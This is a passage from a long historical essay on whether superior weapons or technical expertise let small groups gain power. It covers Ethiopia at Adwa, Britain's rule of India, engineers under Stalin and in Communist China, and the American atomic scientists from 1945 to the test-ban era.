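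Threatened states tend to arm quickly. Hariri and Wingender compared how long countries took to adopt new weapons, allowing for lasting differences between them. Countries at war within ten years of a weapon's invention adopted it about two and a half years sooner, and those with a neighbour that adopted it early did so about three years sooner. Menelik faced threats from the Italians on one border and the Mahdi's followers on another.

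The Khalifa was threatened too, but he found it harder to buy arms. His enemies controlled the Nile to the north and the main Red Sea port, and in 1890 the European powers had agreed to restrict sales of modern rifles across most of Africa. Rifles captured in the 1880s wore out, and his workshops could not make good cartridges. Menelik could reach the coast through a French colony whose merchants were happy to sell to him.

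Ethiopia won at Adwa through political unity and Italian mistakes as well as rifles. Menelik had persuaded the great regional lords to fight together, including those of Tigray, whom Italy had hoped to turn against him. Two chiefs who had been fighting for Italy changed sides a few weeks before the battle. The Italian general, Oreste Baratieri, was short of food and under pressure from Rome to attack. Menelik was also running out of food and might soon have had to send his army home. Baratieri advanced at night with a poor map, one of his brigades went miles too far ahead, and the Ethiopians defeated his columns one at a time.

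The rifles that kept the Italians out also helped Menelik conquer peoples to the south who had few of them, including the kingdoms of Wolayta in 1894 and Kaffa in 1897. His soldiers settled there, and the state ordered the peasants to feed them. People called these settlers *neftenya*, from an Amharic word for a rifle. As with the spread of arms to modern dictators, the weapons benefited a ruler who could buy them. Rifles did not keep the Italians out in 1935, when they came back with tanks, hundreds of aircraft and mustard gas, and occupied Ethiopia until 1941.

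### Better weapons in wars between states

Three episodes are too few to establish how often better weapons win. Hariri and Wingender examined whether, in 103 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, the side that started the war had adopted more types of weapon than its opponent by the year before. Attackers won 70% of the time overall, counting a draw as half a win. Those with more advanced arms won 89% of the time, and those with less advanced arms won 50%.

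Part of this 39-percentage-point gap comes from other advantages well-armed states tend to have. When Hariri and Wingender allowed for which side had more people, industry and troops, the gap fell to 29 points. Allowing for democracy as well reduced it to 22. They do not claim that arms caused the remaining difference. States choose their wars, and one that attacks a better-armed opponent presumably has some other reason to expect success.

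The sample also leaves out most colonial conquest. It draws on a list of wars between states that the list's compilers recognise as members of the international system, and they count Ethiopia as a member only from 1898. The 103 wars therefore include neither Adwa nor Omdurman, and the difference in weapons between the two sides is usually smaller than it was at Omdurman.

Lindley and Schildkraut, using a different database, found that attackers won more than 70% of the time before 1900 but only about a third of the time since 1945. Their figures do not separate well-armed attackers from poorly armed ones, so we can't tell from them whether a lead in weapons now matters less.

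### Why Europe had the lead

Diamond traced Europe's lead to geography. Eurasia had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, and crops spread easily along its east-west axis. Farming supported dense populations, specialists, writing and states. Living close to livestock also exposed people to diseases against which they gradually gained some resistance, and their descendants carried those diseases to the Americas. Guns, steel and horses were the immediate causes of conquest, but all depended on this older advantage.

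Geography of this kind cannot explain why Europe pulled ahead of China, which had farming, writing and gunpowder too. Hoffman's answer is that European rulers fought each other constantly with guns, and got better at making and using them through practice. He modelled war as a contest between two rulers for a prize worth P. Each pays a fixed cost b to take part, and then chooses how many resources z to commit at a political cost c per unit, which is high if subjects resist taxes. The first ruler's chance of winning is z<sub>1</sub> / (z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>). When both choose as well as they can, that chance comes to c<sub>2</sub> / (c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>), and the first ruler's expected gain is

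P × [c<sub>2</sub> / (c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>)]² − b.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 10. If both rulers find taxes equally easy to raise, each expects to gain 15 (100 × ¼ − 10), so both fight and spend heavily. If one finds it three times as hard, he expects to lose 3.75 (100 × 1/16 − 10) and does not fight. The stronger ruler then has no opponent to outspend and little chance to learn. Hoffman thought European rulers resembled the evenly matched pair, while China's emperors often had no comparable rival. The emperors' most dangerous enemies were nomads on horseback, against whom early guns were of limited use.

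This explains why Europeans kept improving their guns, but not how a few hundred of them could use a modest lead to take over an empire. Covey and Restall explain that mainly by local politics. The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Steel and horses made a small band of Spaniards valuable allies, but their local allies supplied most of the army.

Plassey, in Bengal, is a similar case. In 1757 Robert Clive of the British East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, with about 3,000 men, about 2,000 of them Indian. Siraj had about 50,000, but Clive had secretly made an agreement with one of his commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept a large part of the army out of the fight. The Company made Mir Jafar ruler afterwards. Later Indian opponents had good artillery and infantry trained in the European style, but the Company could use Bengal's taxes to pay its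 soldiers more reliably.

### Governing India with a thousand officials

Britain ruled India for much longer than any particular military lead lasted. In 1901 India had almost 300 million people, about a quarter of them under Indian princes. The Indian Civil Service, which held nearly all the senior administrative posts, had only about 1,000 members, most of them British, or about one for every 300,000 people. In British territory, a single district officer was typically responsible for tax collection and order among about a million people.

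These officials entered by an examination that rewarded a good general education, and few had the technical skills of an engineer or gunner. They took orders from a government that answered to London. Their power came from their offices and from the many Indians who carried out their instructions.

Indian clerks kept the records, and Indian policemen and junior magistrates did most of the daily work. In Bengal, after a settlement in 1793, landlords called zamindars collected rent from peasants, paid the state a fixed sum and kept the rest. They had good reason to support a government that protected their estates. More than 500 princes governed about two-fifths of the land under British supervision. Indian taxes paid for all of it, including the British troops stationed there.

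The army was the most delicate part of the arrangement. In early 1857 the Company had more than 230,000 Indian soldiers and only about 40,000 Europeans. Much of its Bengal army mutinied that year, and the British suppressed the rebellion with the help of Sikhs, Gurkhas and other Indian troops who stayed loyal. Afterwards they kept about one British soldier for every two Indian soldiers and gave almost all the artillery to British gunners. An act of 1878 made most Indians obtain a licence to own a gun. The government was deliberately slowing the spread of weapons by keeping artillery for a small group it trusted and making it hard for most Indians to get even ordinary guns.

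None of this could have controlled 300 million people if most of them had refused to cooperate at the same time. Mohandas Gandhi wrote in *Hind Swaraj* (1909), "The English have not taken India; we have given it to them." In 1920 he asked Indians to give up British titles, schools, courts and cloth. They faced the same difficulty as the students in the lecture hall, since anyone who resigned alone lost a salary and changed nothing. Religious and regional divisions made joint action harder, and the government could still imprison the leaders. In 1942 the government used dozens of battalions to crush a revolt against its rule.

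By early 1946 Britain could no longer count on having those battalions. With the war over, British soldiers wanted to go home, and in February about 20,000 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied. The viceroy, Lord Wavell, warned London that he could not hold India much longer. Indians had also risen within the administration. When Britain left in August 1947, fewer than half of the roughly 980 members of the Indian Civil Service were European, and many of the Indian members went on to run the new governments.

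## Engineers in the Soviet Union and China

Few of the officials who governed India could have built the railways they relied on. In *The Engineers and the Price System*, the American economist Thorstein Veblen (1921) considered whether engineers might take charge themselves. The Soviet Union and China later tried to industrialise very quickly, which made engineers extremely valuable to both governments.

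### Veblen's strike of engineers

Veblen argued that transport, coal, steel, oil and electricity had become one interdependent system. A steel mill, for example, soon stops if the coal trains stop. He called engineers the "General Staff" of industry because he believed only they understood how the parts fitted together, and he thought the machines would be junk without their constant attention. Yet the owners hired and dismissed the engineers. Veblen accused the owners of holding back production to keep prices high, and wrote that engineers with a free hand could raise output by 300% to 1,200%. He gave no calculation to support these figures.

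The engineers needed for a strike were far fewer than 1% of the population, but Veblen thought they could paralyse the country's industry within weeks. They could then demand the end of what he called absentee ownership, which covered nearly all shares, bonds and large businesses. A small council of engineers would decide where materials, transport and goods should go. Economists would advise it, and nobody trained in business would hold a responsible post.

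But Veblen wrote the last chapter of *The Engineers and the Price System* to show that owners had nothing to fear "just yet". American engineers worked separately for different employers and were fairly content. The public admired businessmen and regarded technicians as cranks who needed supervision. He also saw that restarting industry would be much harder than stopping it. The engineers would need at least the public's tolerance, and the active help of railwaymen, miners and factory workers. Without this support, he expected a strike by engineers to bring only a short period of hardship.

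### The old specialists

In Russia a different minority, the Bolshevik party, had already dispossessed the owners, but very few of its members were engineers. According to Vidumsky's history of Soviet engineers, *From Inzhener to ITR* (2011), Russia had only about 15,000 engineers at the time of the 1917 revolution, compared with about 40,000 in Britain. By 1928 it had about 18,000. Sheila Fitzpatrick's *Stalin and the Making of a New Elite, 1928-1939* cites a Soviet leader's count of 138 Communist engineers in industrial enterprises that year, less than 1% of the total.

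The party called the engineers it had inherited "bourgeois specialists", though most did not come from property-owning families. Lenin paid them well and let them form an association that the party did not control. The party appointed loyal "red directors" to run the factories and keep watch on the engineers. A survey in 1929 found that about four-fifths of these directors lacked even an elementary education. In practice, therefore, the old engineers made the technical decisions while the directors handled staff and politics. Russia's engineers were therefore scarcer and harder to replace than the American engineers Veblen had in mind.

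Peter Palchinsky, a mining engineer who had helped organise war production under the tsar, wanted engineers to have more say. The Bolsheviks jailed him when they took power. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stalin's Collision Course With 20th-Century Technology*, he escaped death after a friend wrote to Lenin that his talents could be useful. He went back to work in economic planning.

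Saint-Andre's *Revolt of the Engineers, Part III* quotes the historian Loren Graham's account of Palchinsky's ideas. Until then, higher authorities had given engineers problems to solve, but Palchinsky wanted engineers to suggest where industry should grow and what form it should take. He warned the government against building giant dams before it had surveyed the rivers and worked out the cost of transmitting the power. He also criticised the high accident rates and poor housing that came with rapid industrialisation. He wanted influence over economic policy, but there is no real evidence that he plotted to take over the state.

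### The Shakhty and Industrial Party trials

In March 1928 the Soviet government announced that it had found a conspiracy of engineers in the coal-mining town of Shakhty. On 18 May, 53 people went on trial in Moscow, accused of sabotaging the mines on behalf of foreign governments. The case rested mostly on confessions. One defendant tried to withdraw his, telling the court that he had signed it because of threats. The court acquitted four of the accused, and the state executed five.

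The secret police arrested Palchinsky in April 1928 and shot him in 1929. At the next big trial, in late 1930, prosecutors named him as an early leader of a secret "Industrial Party". They accused eight engineers of plotting with 2,000 others to wreck industry, seize the government and help foreign armies invade. The only evidence was the defendants' confessions and testimony from other imprisoned engineers. Letters published after the Soviet Union collapsed show that Stalin had ordered the arrest of the chief defendant, Leonid Ramzin. After reading Ramzin's confession, Stalin told the secret police to question the others about the timing of the invasion.

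The prosecutors thus charged engineers with trying to establish a technocracy. Historians disagree about whether this was a real worry. The encyclopedia article *Shakhty Trial* concludes that by 1931 the campaign had defeated "any nascent threat of technocracy". Vidumsky finds little evidence that Stalin took the threat seriously. There is better evidence that he used the trials against rivals inside the party. Alexei Rykov, the head of the government, had defended the old specialists. In December 1930, days after the second trial ended, the party's leaders accused him of helping the wreckers' cause and replaced him with Stalin's ally Vyacheslav Molotov.

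Between 1928 and 1932, the Soviet police arrested an estimated 2,000 to 7,000 engineers, equal to 11% to 39% of the 1928 total of 18,000. The lower figure is the official Soviet one, and the higher comes from an opposition newspaper with sources inside Russia. According to both sources, most of those arrested were university-trained engineers in heavy industry. There were only a little over 10,000 of these, so their risk was higher. About half of all engineers and technicians in the Donbas coalfield were in prison by the middle of 1931.

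### Why being needed did not protect them

The Soviet state could arrest an engineer and go on using his skill. The secret police lent prisoners to factories and building sites, where they did much the same work as before. N. I. Khrustalev, the chief engineer of the White Sea Canal, was a prisoner convicted of wrecking. An American welder who worked in the new steel city of Magnitogorsk found 20 to 30 prisoner engineers there in 1932. They had good salaries and the best flats available, and one had a horse and cart, but a police agent watched them all. Weber remarked that slaves were also indispensable, and these engineers were close to a literal example.

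The government also found other sources of skill, which Emerson described as one way out of dependence. Around 60,000 new engineers graduated during the first five-year plan, from 1928 to 1932, and the number of engineers working in industry rose from 18,000 to 74,000. Foreign companies such as Ford also helped. From 1929, Ford provided engineers, foremen and detailed drawings for two Soviet car plants, according to ASME, the American society of mechanical engineers.

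The new graduates were often much worse than the people they replaced. By 1936 Soviet institutes taught about 900 separate engineering specialties, with different degrees for designing locomotives and designing railway carriages. Zara Witkin, an American engineer who attended a technical council in 1932, was horrified that none of the engineers there could work out what a building would cost or how much material it needed. The state could still manage because planners now made most of the larger decisions, and badly trained engineers could handle many of the rest. Breaking the work into narrow tasks also made each engineer easier to replace.

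The old engineers did not strike. Workers did not support their association, and many resented the engineers' high pay. During the Industrial Party trial, crowds marched past the courthouse chanting "Death!" Several defendants in both trials had denounced their colleagues. Ramzin, who spoke for three hours about the supposed plot, carried on his research in prison, won a Stalin Prize in 1943 and returned to his professorship. Each engineer could improve his own chances by cooperating with the authorities, which made it nearly impossible for them to resist together.

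Arresting engineers did do harm, and by 1931 the government was no longer willing to accept it. Industry was in chaos, and factories could not count on getting raw materials or food for their workers. In June, Stalin (1931) told industrial managers that a policy of "routing" the old specialists had been right earlier, but that the state should now recruit them and look after them. He claimed that the specialists had changed their attitude, though the arrests had given them reason to say so even if it was untrue.

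The policy changed. Prosecutors in the Moscow region brought 1,620 wrecking cases from January to September 1931 (180 a month) and 56 from October to December (about 19 a month). Engineers gained access to better food shops and housing. In Magnitogorsk in 1935, an average technician earned 1,527 rubles a month and a typical labourer 407.

But the engineers' authority shrank. Since 1929 the red directors had held the final say over technical decisions. In the 1930s a chief engineer needed permission from a government ministry in Moscow to change almost anything about how his factory worked. The engineers' scarcity had brought them better pay and fewer arrests, but the government still decided what to build and where.

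The novelist H. G. Wells, who visited Stalin in 1934, hoped that engineers and other technical people would lead the way to a planned society. Stalin (1934), in *Marxism Versus Liberalism*, replied that the engineer "does not work as he would like to, but as he is ordered". He was describing engineers who worked for capitalists, but by then this was at least as true of Soviet engineers. He also told Wells that even the most talented minority would be helpless without at least the passive support of millions. Veblen had said much the same about engineers who might want to take over.

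### Engineers in the Politburo

A generation later, people with technical training held most of the top posts in the Soviet state. Bailes (1978), in *Technology and Society under Lenin and Stalin*, reported that more than three-quarters of recent members of the Politburo, the committee that ran the party and therefore the country, came from the technical intelligentsia. They included Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, and Nikolai Podgorny, the head of state.

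Brezhnev, Kosygin and Podgorny all joined the party before they finished their engineering degrees, which suggests that their rise was not the takeover by engineers that Veblen thought might one day happen, though the outcome looks similar. The party had deliberately sent people like them to study. In July 1928 it ordered 1,000 members into engineering schools, and each had to have four or five years' experience of organising for the party or a trade union. It also required that at least 65% of students at the new engineering schools be workers or workers' children, and the actual share was about 79%.

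Stalin's purges then emptied the posts above them. Kosygin graduated from a textile institute in 1935, and by 1939 he was the minister in charge of the Soviet textile industry. He rose because he was trained, loyal and available when the police had removed many of his superiors, and his four years' experience of making cloth had little to do with it.

Training did matter. The party had promoted loyal members without any schooling in the 1920s, and it could have done so again, but it chose to educate the next generation. But an engineer who stayed outside the party usually could not rise above a technical post. One who left the Soviet Union told American interviewers, "You can make a career only in the party."

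Ordinary engineers' pay is also hard to reconcile with the idea that engineers ruled. The gap between their wages and workers' wages narrowed steadily after the early 1960s, and by the 1970s a construction engineer earned less than the labourers he directed. A ruling class of engineers would presumably have paid them better. Technical training did not make people loyal to the system either. Bailes found that the largest group of Soviet dissenters, among them the physicist Andrei Sakharov, came from the same technical intelligentsia as the Politburo.

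### The rise of China's red engineers

China had a similar shortage of loyal experts after the Communists won the civil war in 1949. Andreas's *Rise of the Red Engineers* describes two hostile groups: peasant revolutionaries with little education, who held political power, and the old educated elite. Mao Zedong tried to remove the advantages that education brought, which deepened the hostility between the groups. In the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, he encouraged attacks on both. Andreas argues that this common danger brought them together, and that after Mao's death in 1976 they merged into a new ruling class with both political connections and education.

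Over time the same people came to have both party careers and engineering degrees, so engineers neither pushed the party aside nor served only as its hired staff. Tsinghua University in Beijing, China's leading engineering school, had prepared for this since 1953 by choosing politically trusted students to supervise other students while they finished their own courses. Hu Jintao, who led the party from 2002 to 2012, was one of them. He studied hydraulic engineering and worked for several years on dams in the poor western province of Gansu, where the party leader, Song Ping, noticed and promoted him. Hu later ran the party in Tibet and oversaw martial law there in 1989, work that made little direct use of his knowledge of dams.

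In the early 1980s Deng Xiaoping persuaded many old revolutionaries to retire and told the party to promote younger, better-educated officials. The political scientist Cheng Li measured the resulting rise of technocrats, whom he defined as officials who had technical training, had worked in a technical profession and held high office. By his count they made up about 2% of the party's Central Committee in 1982, a quarter in 1987 and more than half in 1997. In 2002 the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership body, had nine members. Eight had trained as engineers and one as a geologist, and four had studied at Tsinghua.

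| Year of party congress | Members of the Standing Committee | Members whose first degree was technical |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 9 | 9 |
| 2007 | 9 | 8 |
| 2012 | 7 | 2 |
| 2017 | 7 | 1 |
| 2022 | 7 | 3 |

These counts include people who never worked as engineers. Xi Jinping, the party's leader since 2012, studied chemical engineering at Tsinghua in the 1970s but went straight into government and military office work, so he would not meet Li's definition.

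Engineers rose in China partly because roughly two-fifths of its university graduates in the mid-1960s had studied engineering, while law and several social sciences had nearly disappeared. Any party that recruited from these graduates would have promoted many engineers. But if it had picked nine graduates at random, the chance that all nine were engineers would have been 0.4<sup>9</sup>, or about 1 in 3,800. Leaders do not reach the top at random, and people from the same university often helped one another, but the party still seems to have actively preferred engineers for a time.

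### The decline, and the return from the arms industry

Engineers' share of China's top posts collapsed after 2007, while the country was building the world's largest high-speed rail network and needed engineers more than ever. This is harder to explain if engineers had gained power because the country depended on them. The older leaders retired on schedule, and the party replaced them with people who had mostly studied law, economics, history or philosophy, subjects that universities had revived after Mao. An elite that held power through its technical skill would have had a reason to resist this change and some means of doing so.

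The best evidence for the opposite view is that technical experts sometimes shaped decisions far outside their field. Around 1980, Song Jian, a specialist in missile control, applied the mathematics of his field to population growth. He calculated that China would have more than 4 billion people within a century if women kept having three children each. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues that his figures, and the prestige of missile science, helped to persuade leaders to limit most couples to one child. Other scholars reply that officials were pressing for one child per couple before his work reached them. If Greenhalgh is right, a missile scientist influenced how many children hundreds of millions of people could have. But party leaders adopted the policy and officials enforced it, and Song had no power to impose or repeal it himself.

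Under Xi, engineers have partly returned to the top leadership, this time from the arms and space industries. The Politburo chosen in 2022 included Ma Xingrui, who had run the main state company for rockets and spacecraft; Yuan Jiajun, who had directed work on the crewed Shenzhou spacecraft; and Zhang Guoqing, who had led one of the country's largest weapons manufacturers. All three had already governed provinces or big cities. A common explanation is that Xi wants people who can manage large technical projects while the United States restricts China's access to advanced technology. The three men had also spent their early careers in closed state companies, so they had fewer ties to rival groups in provincial politics.

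So far the party has had little trouble removing officials like these, even though knowing how to build weapons might seem a better basis for power than knowing how to build dams. Li Shangfu, an aerospace engineer who had directed a satellite launch centre, became defence minister in March 2023 and lost the post seven months later. The party expelled him for corruption in 2024. In December 2023 the authorities removed three senior managers of missile, space and weapons companies from the country's top political advisory body. Ma lost his post as party chief of Xinjiang in July 2025.

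## The atomic scientists after 1945

China's rocket engineers built weapons that several other countries already had, but in the summer of 1945 only the United States had an atomic bomb, and only a small number of scientists and engineers understood how it worked. If mastering a weapon could make its inventors powerful, these people had a better chance than anyone before them.

### Who built the bomb and who gave the orders

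The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found a once-secret personnel report that put the project's peak workforce at 125,310, in June 1944. Turnover was high, and at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, about a fifth of the construction workers left every month. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the bomb before the war ended. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, had at most a couple of thousand workers.

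Most workers on the Manhattan Project did not know what they were making. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran it, wanted each person to know only what their job required. According to the Nuclear Museum, employees wore coloured badges showing their clearance, and generally only the top scientists and engineers knew that the goal was a bomb. Many of the others learned this from the radio after the attack on Hiroshima. *Life* magazine guessed in August 1945 that a few dozen people had understood the whole project and perhaps a thousand more had known it involved atoms. The guess was probably low, but even several thousand would have been a small part of the workforce.

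Scientists had started the project. In 1939 the refugee physicist Leo Szilard helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt, warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, says scientists lost the lead in 1942, when the Army took command and they moved to "a supporting role". Physicists in Chicago, who had built the first nuclear reactor, were disappointed when Groves put the chemical company DuPont in charge of the plutonium plants.

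In September 1944 the first large reactor at Hanford kept shutting itself down because a by-product, xenon, was absorbing the neutrons that sustained the reaction. DuPont's engineers had installed many spare fuel tubes, which some scientists had considered too cautious. The operators filled these tubes with uranium, which gave the reactor enough power to overcome the xenon. The physicists were thus one of several groups whose skill the project could not do without, as Goldberg (1995) also points out in *Groves and the Scientists*.

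Groves answered to a small committee, to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and to the president. Secrecy gave these men unusual freedom. Congress approved much of the money under vague headings, and officials repeatedly turned away a Senate committee that wanted to investigate the spending. Its chairman, Harry Truman, received a full account only after he became president in April 1945. A very small group did control the bomb, but it consisted mostly of officials and officers rather than scientists.

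### The Franck Report

Many scientists had joined the project because they feared a German bomb. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some tried to influence how their own government would use the weapon. Seven members of the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, formed a committee under the physicist James Franck. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) said they had no authority on national policy, but felt a duty to speak because they knew of a danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

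The Franck Report of June 1945 argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, since foreign scientists knew the basic physics and the Soviet Union almost certainly had uranium. Other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years, or draw level in eight or ten if America kept working intensively on the bomb. The report held that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement needed. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan still would not surrender, America could use the bomb with the approval of other countries and its own public.

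Franck took the report to Washington, where one of Stimson's aides told him falsely that Stimson was away. Historians do not know whether Stimson read it. The Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on the bomb, had already recommended using it without warning. Four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, then advised the committee on whether to hold a demonstration. The Scientific Panel's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945) rejected a demonstration because the four could think of none likely to end the war. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems that the bomb raised.

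In July the director of the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists. Only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily, and 46% preferred a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender. Szilard gathered 70 signatures for a petition to Truman, but it did not reach the president before the bombing.

One objection from outside the laboratories did change the plan. A group of scientists and air force officers had put Kyoto on the list of targets. Stimson, who as secretary of war could act without a petition, removed it because of the city's cultural importance.

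The Franck committee was nearly right about how long the American monopoly would last. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Nobody can know whether a demonstration would have ended the war or made an agreement on nuclear weapons more likely.

### The campaign for civilian control

The scientists had more success once they could speak in public. In October 1945 Truman backed the War Department's May-Johnson bill, which would have set up a commission to control all atomic research. Military officers could have held its top posts, and scientists who broke its secrecy rules could have gone to prison for up to ten years. The House committee in charge of the bill planned a single day of hearings. Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, with some misgivings, but it appalled many scientists at Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee.

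The atomic scientists set up the Federation of Atomic Scientists, with a small office in Washington and one secretary. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, they won a second day of hearings on the original bill and the support of trade unions, farmers and the League of Women Voters. Truman withdrew his backing for the bill. A Senate committee spent much of November and December learning about nuclear physics from scientists, and its chairman, Brien McMahon, introduced a new bill. Groves opposed it, but Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

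The Atomic Energy Act gave bombs, plants and nuclear materials to a commission of five civilians, but scientists did not control it. Truman chose a lawyer, David Lilienthal, as chairman, and only one of the first five commissioners was a physicist. Only the president could order the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces. The National WWII Museum credits the scientists with loosening the restrictions on sharing knowledge, but the restrictions were not loosened as much as they had hoped. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had alarmed Congress, and the final Act allowed the death penalty for passing on atomic secrets with intent to harm the country.

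The campaign is still the best example of atomic scientists changing a major decision against the wishes of the officials above them. They did it by persuading voters and members of Congress, as any other lobby would. People listened to them because they had built the bomb, but they had no vote on the bill.

### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test, the government had to decide whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, which could be about a thousand times more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima. The commission's General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October 1949. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the bomb. Six wrote that it "should never be produced", because using it would slaughter a vast number of civilians. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it evil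 "in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to renounce it too. The committee also thought America's stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb.

This was about as strong as expert advice can be, and it came from people who knew more about the subject than anyone in the cabinet. But the Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against the hydrogen bomb. It normally decided whether to develop new weapons, but this time its members told the president that they could not settle the matter, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Other physicists, above all Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, were lobbying for the bomb, as were the military and Senator McMahon, whom the scientists had counted as an ally in 1946. On 31 January 1950 Truman met three advisers for about seven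 minutes and ordered the work to continue.

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York, who had directed a laboratory that designed hydrogen bombs, concluded a quarter of a century later that the committee's advice had been basically correct. Oppenheimer, however, changed his mind after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, and came to think that the Soviet Union would inevitably build a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested its first in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in 1955.

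### Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer's advice had made him enemies, including Lewis Strauss, who had argued for the hydrogen bomb as a commissioner and became the commission's chairman in 1953. That December the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and in April and May 1954 a three-man board questioned him and other witnesses in private. The charges concerned his friendships with Communists before the war, a false story he had told security officers in 1943, and the hydrogen bomb. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reproduces exchanges in which the commission's lawyer made him admit that the 1949 advice had opposed the whole programme and not just a rushed version of it. Teller testified that he would feel safer if public matters were in other hands.

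The commission voted four to one in June to withdraw Oppenheimer's clearance. It found "fundamental defects" in his character and did not accuse him of disloyalty or of mishandling secrets. He still had his knowledge of bombs, but he could no longer see new secret work or advise the government on it.

In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision. According to the Washington Examiner's *Oppenheimer wrongly stripped of security clearance, US says*, she found that the commission's leaders had wanted to discredit him in public debates over nuclear policy. If she was right, they considered his influence a threat, though they were able to end it with a vote.

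### Why knowledge did not become rule

About 84% of the Manhattan Project's spending up to the end of 1945 went on Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the uranium and plutonium, and only 4% on Los Alamos, which designed the bomb. Orwell had expected the bomb's cost to favour a few powerful states, and within those states it also favoured governments over scientists. A physicist who knew every detail of the design still had no factory, no uranium and no bomber. Even a stolen bomb, though able to destroy a city, would have been little use for governing one or collecting its taxes.

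The scientists could still refuse to work, but few did during the war. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up on a bomb, and the project went on without him. After Japan's surrender so many people left that the laboratory struggled. Groves responded by planning 300 new houses and a better water supply, much as Stalin had offered his engineers better housing and food. Oppenheimer also left, and his successor, Norris Bradbury, ran the laboratory for 25 years.

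The scientists also seldom agreed. Compton, Fermi and Lawrence had sat with Oppenheimer on the panel that rejected a demonstration of the atomic bomb in 1945, but in 1949 Lawrence supported developing the hydrogen bomb while Fermi and Oppenheimer opposed it. Truman would have had eminent physicists on his side whatever he decided.

### Fuchs and the end of the monopoly

Scientists had more power to share the bomb's design than to rule with the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, worked on the plutonium bomb and passed its design to Soviet agents. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of that design. Theodore Hall, also a physicist, independently began passing secrets to the Soviets as a teenager because he feared an American monopoly on the bomb.

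Historians are uncertain how much the spies mattered. A common estimate is that they saved the Soviet Union one or two years, but its main difficulty was a shortage of uranium ore, and some historians think that checking the stolen information took as much time as the information saved. Soviet physicists could have designed a bomb themselves, as the Franck committee had warned. The espionage probably shortened an American monopoly that was ending anyway. Fuchs confessed in January 1950 and spent nine years in a British prison.

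The bomb's spread to the Soviet Union strengthened a second government and did nothing for ordinary people in either country. Lavrentiy Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police, headed the Soviet project, which by Wellerstein's account may have employed about 600,000 people. Being indispensable gave the physicists some protection. In 1949 Soviet officials cancelled a conference that was to condemn parts of modern physics as bourgeois, reportedly after Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, warned that this would endanger the bomb. Soviet geneticists, whom Stalin did not need for a weapon, had already lost their posts in a similar campaign.

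### The test ban

Scientists had more lasting influence on the negotiations to end nuclear tests. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. That summer experts from eight countries met in Geneva to work out whether a ban could be checked. They agreed that a network of about 170 land stations and some ships could detect most explosions down to about five kilotons, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then stopped testing for almost three years.

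New American measurements then suggested that small underground explosions would be harder to distinguish from earthquakes than previously thought. Teller and his colleagues argued that a country could also muffle a test by setting it off in a huge cavern. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Experts had therefore helped to decide which tests governments thought they could safely ban, but they could not decide whether there would be a treaty. Teller urged the Senate to reject the 1963 treaty, but it voted 80 to 19 in favour.

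By then Seaborg, who had signed the Franck Report, was chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. President Kennedy had appointed him, and the commission carried out hundreds of underground tests while he was chairman.

### Eisenhower's warning

President Dwight Eisenhower's farewell address of 17 January 1961 is famous for its warning about the "military-industrial complex", the combination of a large army and a large arms industry. Eisenhower (1961) also warned that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite", which people often quote as a prediction of rule by experts.

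In the passage just before it, he described the reverse danger, that federal jobs and money might dominate the country's scholars. He said research had become so expensive that a government contract was replacing curiosity as the reason to do it. He called the power of a scientific elite an "equal and opposite danger", and said that statesmen had to balance such forces within a democracy. That evening, the news agency UPI blended his warnings about the military-industrial complex and the scientific elite. Eaton (1961), in *Eisenhower cautions against 'Military-Industrial Complex' in farewell address*, reported that the president had cautioned against a "military-scientific industrial elite".

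York, who had worked for Eisenhower, later asked him whom he had in mind. By York's account, Eisenhower named Teller and the rocket designer Wernher von Braun. Both had gained their influence by persuading officials and the public to pay for bigger weapons and rockets, and they depended on government money to build them.

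## How technical skill is distributed today

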